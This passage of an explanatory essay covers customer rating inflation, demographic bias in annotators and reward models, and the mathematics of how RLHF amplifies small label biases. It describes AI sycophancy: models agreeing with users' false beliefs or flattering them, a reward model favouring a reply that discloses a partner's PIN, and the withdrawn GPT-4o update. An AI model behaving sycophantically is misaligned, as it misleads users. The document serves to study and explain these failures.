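where $p_i$ is the share of ratings with score $i$. If all five scores are equally common, a rating carries $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. If 85% of ratings are five stars and the other four scores have 3.75% each, it carries

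$$0.85 \times 0.23 + 0.15 \times 4.74 \approx 0.9 \text{ bits}$$

In a rough picture of 2007, with 33% five-star ratings and the rest spread evenly, a rating still carries almost 2.3 bits on average. In the inflated market, a five-star rating carries only 0.23 bits because customers already expect it. Most of the information in that market comes from the few ratings below five stars.

Entropy only sets an upper limit on how much ratings can reveal about quality. If customers picked each of the five scores with equal probability, regardless of the work, the ratings would have the maximum entropy of 2.3 bits but reveal nothing about quality. Filippas and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between freelancers. The share that these differences couldn't explain, which is noise, rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016.

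That calculation assumes the true spread of ability among freelancers stayed the same. It also understates noise for freelancers with few jobs, because an average computed from only two scores will always fit them fairly well. If the typical number of jobs per freelancer grew, some of the measured increase in noise would come from this understatement shrinking. Filippas and colleagues got similar results with different minimum numbers of jobs, so noise probably did increase, even if the exact figures are wrong.

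Ratings can be informative in large numbers even when each one reveals little. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type with over 95% accuracy, even though the ratings were biased. This result is much less reassuring for someone hiring a freelancer who has finished three jobs than for someone buying from a seller with thousands of sales.

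Inflation may hurt newcomers in another way. *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022) describes research on a platform that raised the ratings it showed for all its restaurants. Sales went up, but customers had less reason to risk an unfamiliar restaurant when every one looked excellent. They tried new places less often, and sales became more concentrated among the popular ones.

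### A slight reluctance to give the top mark

Rating inflation can also make a small prejudice matter more. Suppose customers withhold five stars from a Black worker in one out of every twenty jobs for which they would have given five stars to a white worker. When 33% of jobs would otherwise get five stars, this raises the Black worker's share of ratings below five stars from 67% to 68.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. When 85% would, it raises that share from 15% to 19.3%. In the second case, the Black worker gets over a quarter more ratings below five stars than an equally good white colleague, and customers in that market read such ratings as a warning.

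Hannák and colleagues found that ratings on TaskRabbit averaged 98% positive for white workers and 97% for Black workers. Black workers therefore received 50% more thumbs down, three per hundred ratings compared with two, though prejudice may not explain the whole difference.

Inflation could also hide prejudice. A prejudiced customer who privately thinks one worker deserves four stars and another deserves three may be too polite to give either less than five. Inflation could narrow or widen the racial gap in ratings, depending on whether prejudiced customers feel the same pressure to be nice to everyone. Filippas and colleagues didn't compare workers by race or gender, so we can't tell from their data which happens.

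### Would annotators and chatbot users inflate?

Rating inflation on platforms seems to come mainly from sympathy for the person being rated, fear of how that person will react, and scores that other people can see and act on. Filippas and colleagues did not study these causes in AI training, so what follows is an analogy.

An annotator who prefers one AI-written retirement toast to another doesn't hurt anyone's career or risk an angry email from someone who was rated poorly, and no future customer will see the score. The annotator may well worry about the company that pays for the work, but that is a reason to follow the instructions or agree with colleagues, not to be generous. And an annotator who is choosing the better of two replies can't give both a top mark.

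This changes when annotators rate each other. If a data company asks senior annotators to score the work of junior ones, and uses the scores to decide who gets more work, a low score harms a colleague who may find out about it. Inflation seems quite likely there, and would make careless annotators harder for the company to spot.

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is roughly like the employers before March 2015, who gave fairly candid private scores that went only to the platform. But some users may be polite to a chatbot out of habit, and the wine ratings suggest that scores can drift upward even when there is no worker to protect. So thumbs-up rates could inflate, though probably less than ratings of drivers, and they may be lopsided for other reasons.

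A developer who saw thumbs-up rates rise would also need to work out whether the replies had improved. The method from the labour market might help, by comparing the ratings with what users write in their next message. If users clicked thumbs up more often but sounded no happier, their standards would probably have dropped. The comparison wouldn't detect flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered really are more satisfied.

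## Do the same biases appear in the ratings used to train AI?

Different groups of raters score the same AI replies differently, and part of the difference carries over into models trained on their scores. Reward models tend to give a text a lower score when a program has rewritten it in African American Language. Results on text that people wrote are mixed, though, and the tests don't show whether human raters are the cause. There is little evidence either way on rating inflation.

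### Who finds a reply toxic?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read five exchanges with a chatbot and rated every reply for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, so that the groups wouldn't differ because they had read about different topics. The replies came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, and some of the replies were vile.

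About three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same score. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much ratings differed by country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, while accounting for some people rating more harshly than others.

The paper reports that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The tables in its appendix show that this is a change in odds, not in scores. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. The last column below does the same conversion for every clear difference in the study:

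| Raters | Question | Odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing if half the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyping | 21% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 27% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 28% higher | 56% |
| Black, compared with white | Emotionally aware | 44% higher | 59% |
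| Black, compared with white | Sensitive | 58% higher | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 41% lower | 37% |

(The paper's abstract gives the conservatives' 27.9% as the figure for emotional awareness, but in the regression it belongs to sensitivity.)

The researchers estimated 70 differences, and only these seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four significant differences, but most of the seven are much too strong to be explained by chance, so the main gaps are probably real. Germans and Americans didn't clearly differ on any question.

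The groups differed on only some questions, so a general habit of giving high marks or ticking "agree" doesn't explain the pattern. Black participants gave higher marks than white participants for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but found the replies about as toxic and as helpful. Men differed from women only on the two questions about harm.

Within one question, though, a gap between groups could still reflect leniency, which would disappear once the developer trains on comparisons. The regression estimates a single average difference for each group, so it can't show whether men and women object to different replies.

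### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They turned the scores into comparisons and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They did this with seven language models and used another AI, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the results for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and emotional awareness, as yes or no.

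Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five replies in a hundred, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. Each effect appeared only on the question that the ratings were about. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings were equally emotionally aware.

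These effects are small, but some of the overall effects of training were small too. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.24, about seven times the gap between women and men. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gaps between groups are more than half that size.

GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on white and liberal participants' ratings higher for emotional awareness, but this doesn't show that those participants are better at teaching it. Two human experts agreed with 85% of the 50 judgements they checked, but the groups in the survey had disagreed about which replies were emotionally aware. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may well seem more emotionally aware to Black users, but the researchers didn't ask the groups to rate the trained models' replies.

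AI judges can also match some groups' standards more closely than others'. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four open models label social media posts and comments for things like hate speech and violence, then compared the results with individual human annotators' labels. The models' labels consistently diverged from those of particular demographic groups. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but it can't show which raters make the model better.

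### When is a gap between groups a bias?

Two exchanges from the study show why this is hard to settle. In one, the user asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model accepts the premise and blames their upbringing and education. In the other, the user complains crudely about women, and the model answers that women are a blessing, intelligent and nurturing.

Participants had a written definition of toxicity that included disrespect and attacks on a gender. Someone who read that definition and found the reply about Australian women harmless made a mistake under the study's rules. If men make that mistake more often than women, the gap between their ratings is an error, and the developer has good reason to correct it.

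The reply that calls women nurturing is a stereotype under the study's definition, but a rater could reasonably also find it kind. Participants also rated as stereotyping a third of the replies they rated as emotionally aware. Whether the model took proper account of an angry user's feelings depends on what the rater thinks an angry user needs, which the definition doesn't specify.

A rough way to tell a mistake from a difference in preference is to check whether raters still disagree once they understand both the text and the instructions. If they do, they probably want different things from the model, and averaging their answers or siding with the majority means choosing whose wishes count. If explaining the text removes the disagreement, the original ratings contained a mistake.

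Demographic groups are also a crude guide to what people want. In toxicity ratings, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who trains on "women's preferences" is combining ratings from many women who disagree with each other.

Some differences between groups of raters lead to target bias. A rater who doesn't know a dialect may mistake an ordinary phrase in it for an insult. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that tweets in African American Language were more likely than others to be labeled "offensive". Better information would correct at least part of this bias, so it counts as error.

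### The same reply in two dialects

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Mire and colleagues tested how 17 reward models score text written in it. Their design resembles that of the bookstore videos, except that the dialect changes and the meaning is supposed to stay the same.

They started from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. Dropping the programming questions left 1,843 prompts. They rewrote the prompts and replies in AAL with a program that follows fixed rules for grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

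When both replies were in AAL, all 17 models were worse at picking the better one. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In the iPhone example, one model ranked a refusal higher when the replies were in mainstream English, but ranked the reply that gave away the PIN higher when they were in AAL.

This drop means that the reward model is less reliable on AAL text, so it would provide a worse training signal for the policy there. It doesn't show a penalty for AAL itself, because a flat penalty on both replies would cancel out. The figure also depends on the reply people preferred in mainstream English still being the better one after translation.

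The researchers tested for a penalty by scoring the same reply in both dialects. All 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher score on average, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The mainstream version also scored higher when the prompt was in AAL. That result matters most for RLHF, since two replies to the same AAL speaker could easily differ in how closely they match the speaker's dialect.

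The results were much less clear on 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Six models favored mainstream English, nine favored AAL, and two did not clearly favor either.

One explanation is that the rule-based translations are clumsy, since a reward model may give lower scores to awkward writing in any dialect. AAL-speaking linguistics students gave texts from the program's spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The tweets don't answer a prompt, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank, which reward models aren't built for. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) also examines what appears to be the main tweet collection. The crowd workers who translated those tweets into standard English were also told to change vocabulary and formality, so the pairs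 differ in more than dialect.

There is therefore strong evidence that reward models give lower scores to AAL produced by a program, but only weak evidence that they do so for AAL as people write it. A much better test would use realistic chatbot replies written in both dialects by AAL speakers, which Mire and colleagues suggest collecting.

Even a clear preference for mainstream replies need not come from prejudice. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and co-authors in which AAL speakers themselves rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some people may not want a company's software to imitate how they talk. The developer would get the same label from an AAL speaker who prefers the mainstream reply for that reason as from a white annotator who prefers it because they think AAL sounds uneducated.

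### Did the raters cause it?

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it could have acquired a bias against AAL before it was trained on any ratings. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text, most of which isn't in AAL. Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models, so they couldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the raters. They also found little AAL in the preference datasets, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy even if no annotator was prejudiced.

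Later research supports the view that some of the problem comes before the ratings. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models that had been pretrained but not yet trained on human ratings. It gave them the same problems in both dialects and measured how well they predicted each next word or piece of a word. On average, the probability they gave the actual next piece was only about 57% as high in the AAL version as in the standard one. A reward model built on such a model starts with a weaker grasp of AAL, though poor prediction doesn't by itself mean that it will score AAL lower.

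Yang also audited ten reward models and found much less consistency than Mire and colleagues had. Eight of the ten gave the same correct answer different scores depending on the dialect of the problem, but the gaps were small. They favoured standard English on algorithm problems and AAL on logic and planning problems. In one family of reward models, the gap changed direction depending on whether the underlying model had been through instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. If annotators simply disliked AAL, the pattern would probably be steadier. However, Yang varied the dialect of the question rather than the reply, so the audit does not directly retest the penalty on replies.

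*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines six chat models rather than reward models. All six assigned a higher probability to a mainstream continuation, even after text in AAL, and differences in grammar had the strongest effect. Because the models had undergone both pretraining and later tuning, we can't tell from these results which stage produced the bias either.

To find the source, researchers could show annotators the same reply in two dialects and see which one they pick, or train two reward models from the same starting point on labels from different annotators. None of these audits included either test. In the video and online-class experiments on customer ratings, researchers observed raters directly, so there is better evidence of prejudice among customers than among annotators.

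### When the prompt reveals who is asking

A reward model might also score a reply differently because of what the prompt reveals about the user. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests this by keeping the reply fixed and changing the race or gender in the prompt. The same reply got a higher reward with the white version of the prompt in 69% of comparisons, and with the male version in 74%.

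This sounds alarming, but most of it should cancel, because the policy learns by comparing replies that share a prompt.

A smaller part of the effect doesn't cancel. Scoring replies with the white version of the prompt instead of the Black version added 0.331 points for replies written for the white version, but only 0.153 for replies written for the Black version. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus that a reply gets for being scored with the prompt it was written for. For gender the bonus is about 0.15. Training therefore rewards the policy for adjusting its replies to the user's apparent race and gender. Sometimes that will be helpful, as with a medical question where sex matters, and sometimes it will mean answering with a stereotype.

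Rating pictures is more like rating drivers or waiters, because a person in a picture has an apparent race and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examines the reward models used for image generators and finds that scores differ by the race and gender of the person shown, most of all when the prompt names an occupation. Two pictures of "a doctor" can easily show people of different races, so this kind of bias would often not cancel out when their scores are compared.

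The results of this type of audit depend heavily on the cue used to signal the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two warnings from research on language models. Tonneau and co-authors ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Vohra and Ravikiran preplanned 36 comparisons, using applications for things like jobs and loans that differed only in the applicant's name. None showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank the applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as the names did. A reward model could therefore pass a test that uses names and still fail one that uses dialect.

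### Do thumbs and scores inflate?

Detecting rating inflation requires ratings from several years and an independent measure of quality. The labour-market study had nine years of both. Most of the available chatbot figures come from a single point in time, so they can show how high ratings are but not whether raters have become more lenient.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, reports 563,612 thumbs ratings, 79.8% of them positive. These ratings are less uniformly positive than TaskRabbit's, where the figure was about 98%. By the entropy measure, a rating can carry up to 0.73 bits of information for Claude, but only 0.14 bits for TaskRabbit.

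Few users click at all, however. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using a coding assistant rated about 200 of its responses, or 0.6% of turns in the conversations. If satisfied and dissatisfied users aren't equally likely to click, the share of thumbs up can be far from the share of satisfied users:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{\text{satisfied}}{\text{dissatisfied}} \times \frac{\text{click rate if satisfied}}{\text{click rate if dissatisfied}}$$

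*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to click a rating. If that were true of Claude's users, 79.8% positive ratings would mean that about 91% of replies satisfied people. If satisfied users were instead twice as likely to click, the same ratings would mean that only about 66% of replies did.

Whether feedback is mostly positive or negative seems to depend heavily on how users give it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two large collections of logged chats and finds that users' later messages often contain complaints and rarely praise, the opposite of the pattern in thumbs ratings. People who get a bad answer probably type a complaint because they want a better one, which clicking a thumb doesn't get them. Neither thumbs ratings nor written messages are a fair sample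 of how satisfied users are.

A constant bias can't produce a trend, so it wouldn't interfere with detecting inflation. But users' clicking habits may also change over time. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes these habits stay fixed while the buttons stay the same. Under that assumption, any rise in the share of thumbs up must come from better replies, so the method would count inflation as improvement.

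Paid annotators' scores seem less likely than customers' ratings to cluster at the top. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people who rated the same reply for helpfulness on the five-point scale gave differing scores 86% of the time. If they had given five stars as often as the employers did in 2016 (for 85% of jobs), three raters would have differed only about 39% of the time. But each participant rated just five replies in about ten minutes, so the study doesn't show whether annotators who do the job for years would rate the same way.

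Leniency largely cancels out in pairwise data because it raises the ratings of both replies, unless a developer builds the comparisons from old scores. If annotators rated one model's replies in 2024 and its successor's in 2026, and became more lenient in between, the newer replies would win too often. The reward model could then learn to favour whatever else is typical of newer replies, such as their length or layout, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

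### An untested idea about distressed annotators

Annotators' judgements could also shift over time in a way that comparison doesn't remove. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under prolonged stress may start to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off giving advice. They present no data from RLHF annotators to support this hypothesis.

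The idea is plausible. Metz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that can affect a person's feedback. Reporters and researchers have also documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who read violent and abusive material for low pay and with little support. Some of these workers may later compare chatbot replies, and that job may also expose them to distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who do preference ranking.

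Such a shift would differ from inflation, because an annotator who has come to value comfort over advice may choose a different reply.

Hiring more annotators wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose an annotator in a normal state is equally likely to pick either of two replies, and a distressed one picks the comforting reply 65% of the time. If a fifth of the judgements come from distressed annotators, the comforting reply wins

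$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 53\%$$

of the time, whether the developer collects a thousand judgements or a million. A reward model that fits those choices gives the comforting reply a lead of 0.12 points.

Shared working conditions create a separate problem, which is that annotators' errors may go together. With $n$ annotators in each workplace and a correlation of $\rho$ between their judgements, the data are worth less than the headcount suggests by a factor of

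$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With 200 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, and 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, but not larger. It could also mislead a developer who takes agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

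They suggest several tests. If they are right, an annotator's preference for validating replies should grow with exposure to distressing material. Models trained on such data should also be unusually comforting when users write about grief or loneliness, but not when they ask about train times. A model's tone is weak evidence, since a company may have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. Tracking individual annotators would be more convincing, but it requires records of who judged what and when, which AI developers and their data contractors mostly hold. Even then, annotators who see more distressing prompts may also be doing different tasks. Assigning the distressing prompts at random would solve this problem.

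## How does a small bias in the labels become a habit of the model?

In the hypothetical case of the distressed annotators, the comforting reply won 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scored it 0.12 points higher. Even a gap this small can lead the model to give the comforting reply most of the time after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens.

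They use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. Muscle can't turn into fat. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include flattery and validating feelings.

### From raters' choices to the model's behaviour

The bias enters when raters compare a reply that agrees with the user's mistake and a reply that corrects it. Let $P$ be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues convert $P$ into log-odds, which are zero when raters are evenly split, and average them over all such mixed pairs:

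$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Fitting a reward model to raters' choices does the reverse, estimating score gaps from how often raters prefer each reply. If there are unlimited comparisons and raters' choices fit the formula, the reward model scores agreeing replies higher than corrections by $B$ on average.

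The developer then trains the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this step. The best possible trade-off between the two is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a reply, $r$ its reward, and $Z$ a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts compared with the penalty.

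Suppose raters pick replies with an irrelevant trait, such as opening with a compliment, 55% of the time. The reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. If $\beta$ is 10, training multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{10 \times 0.20}$, which is about 7.4. A base model that shows the trait half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so the trained model has odds of 7.4 to 1 and shows the trait about 88% of the time.

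The same calculation for other values gives:

| Base model shows the trait | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

In the first row, the model shows the trait exactly as often as raters pick it when $\beta$ is 1, and it is more one-sided than the raters for any larger $\beta$. The bottom row shows that a trait rare in the base model can stay uncommon even under strong training.

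Many papers instead define $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, so the exponent is $r/\beta$. In that notation, $\beta$ is 0.1 in the 88% example, and a larger $\beta$ means less amplification.

The example also assumes that replies with and without the trait are otherwise equally good, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real training, so the 88% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. The models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups' ratings differed by far less.

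### The covariance result

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need the two kinds of reply to be equally good. Take all the replies the base model might write to a prompt, and give each the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Training makes a behaviour more common if replies that show it tend to have larger weights, and less common if they tend to have smaller ones. If $g$ is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, then

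$$\text{share after training} - \text{share before} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the compliment example, replies with the trait have a weight of 7.4 and the others have a weight of 1, so the average weight is 4.2. The covariance is 1.6, and dividing it by 4.2 gives 0.38, which is the increase from 50% to 88% in the share of replies with the trait.

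The covariance is zero if the base model always or never shows the behaviour, because there is no variation to select from. A model that reliably answers that muscle can't turn into fat, even when the user believes it can, would therefore hardly become more sycophantic on that question.

Under the formula, a behaviour can become more common even if raters don't care about it. If compliments happen to come with clearer explanations, and raters choose responses for their explanations, compliments become more common too.

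Sycophancy is also harder to spot in the data than a lean towards one opinion. If raters favour answers that agree with whoever asked, the reward model can learn to reward agreement with users on both sides of an argument. A developer could balance the dataset perfectly between left-wing and right-wing prompts and still train a sycophantic model.

### Rare but strong preferences

Shapira and colleagues show that training does not always increase agreement, even when raters usually pick the agreeing reply.

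Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections are curt and have a reward of 0, and the other 5% explain the mistake so well that they have a reward of 3. Raters would pick the agreeing reply in 70% of pairs that contain one agreeing reply and one correction. If the base model agrees half the time, training with a $\beta$ of 1 raises agreement to 58%, but a $\beta$ of 2 lowers it to 26%. This happens because the weight $e^{\beta r}$ grows fastest with $\beta$ for the replies with the highest reward, which here are the well-explained corrections.

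Rare terrible replies can also cause light training to reduce agreement, even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds of an agreeing reply winning are −0.09, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training makes it more common again, because the model stops writing the terrible replies and keeps writing the other agreeing ones.

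A developer who knows only how often raters choose agreement therefore can't be sure which way training will push.

The theory is also weaker when raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It then guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only if

$$B > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points makes the right-hand side 0.22, more than the 0.20 in the compliment example. A bias that small could still get through, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

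### How often do reward models favour a false belief?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. They had a language model write 128 replies to each prompt, telling it to support the user's view in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. Three small public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

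These reward models usually gave the truthful corrections a higher average score, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, which is often enough to matter.

The instructions probably affected more than agreement. Replies written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also have no clear mistake to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. I would treat the 30 to 40% as a rough figure for these reward models, not as an estimate for commercial ones, which are often much larger.

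The researchers then tested whether selection by reward changes behaviour as predicted. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If replies differed only in one rewarded trait, and half of them had it, the best of four would have it 94% of the time, however small the reward for it, because only one of the four needs to have the trait.

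As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model leaned towards agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This matches the predicted direction, but the test is not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into the two groups and selected the replies. The test did use replies from a different language model, so the reward model's bias wasn't specific to one model's writing. In a separate comparison, a public model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

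None of these tests involved new human raters. The conclusion that biased raters produce a biased reward model rests on the proof, so we need separate evidence of how biased raters are.

### Do raters favour agreement?

Raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, though often for good reasons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets of human comparisons. The researchers used an AI grader to score how strongly each reply agreed with the user, then checked whether raters had preferred the one that agreed more.

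| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Share that agreed more, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is close to the 55% in the compliment example. But these figures include cases where the user was right, and a rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim isn't biased. When users made correct factual claims, raters in all three datasets tended to prefer more agreeable replies.

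The datasets differ most when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In HH-RLHF the margin was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply won more often, by 2.3 points. Raters therefore don't have one fixed preference for agreement.

Raters may also favour a reply more for its manner than its substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

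### Should users rate replies to their own prompts?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt will favor sycophantic replies more than independent raters will. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may prefer a reply that says so because they think it is correct. An independent rater may not share the mistake, and would then have one less reason to prefer that reply.

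The figures on moral and personal claims partly fit this idea. Chatbot Arena's raters, who are users judging replies to their own prompts, favoured agreement with mistaken claims most strongly. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF only judged replies as if they had written the requests.

This evidence is weak, though, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and AI models, and HH-RLHF has the largest margin for agreement overall. Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, includes prompts that raters wrote themselves, yet shows almost no preference for agreement. A better test would have the person who wrote a mistaken prompt and several strangers judge the same pair of replies. Numaya and colleagues collected both kinds of rating for casual chats, but they were studying style rather than false beliefs.

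If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data is especially risky, because chatbot users nearly always rate replies to their own messages.

### Amplification during training

The formula for the trained policy describes the result of an ideal training run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed real runs. They used an AI judge because they could control what it rewarded. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with grading rules that favoured the value and another with rules that favoured its opposite.

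After 10 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This is good evidence that training can gradually amplify a bias in the reward. The experiment doesn't show how often developers create such a bias by accident, because the researchers deliberately picked values that made AI judges favour agreement, and 20 random values gave gaps in both directions.

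A model can develop a habit even without biased labels. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included a hint from the user, for example that someone else had suggested D. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs.

When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. This makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A model better at arithmetic would probably have gained less from following the hints.

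Soubki and colleagues describe each training step with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

$$\text{change in the average trait} = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The equation is the same covariance result, applied one step at a time. Its estimates closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy, but the equation holds by definition, so the match mainly confirms that the researchers measured both sides well. The equation can't predict the effect of the next step.

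The hint experiment suggests that a model trained on preference data could learn to agree with users instead of checking whether they are right, a possibility Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise. If users are usually right, fair and careful raters will usually pick the reply that agrees with the user, so the model could become sycophantic even if every label is correct.

### The GPT-4o update

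OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update may be an example of this amplification in a real product. The update added the reward for thumbs ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The theory helps explain how they could do harm together. When a developer adds up several rewards, the gap between two replies' total scores is the weighted sum of the gaps under each reward. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing replies 0.3 points below corrections, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.5 points above. With 90% of the weight on the main reward, the combined gap is −0.22, and with a $\beta$ of 10, a base model that agrees half the time would agree 10% of the time after training. With equal weights, the gap is +0.10 and the model would agree 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they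 fit OpenAI's explanation that the update weakened the main reward.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. The model generally did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it because of those positive signals, a decision it later called wrong.

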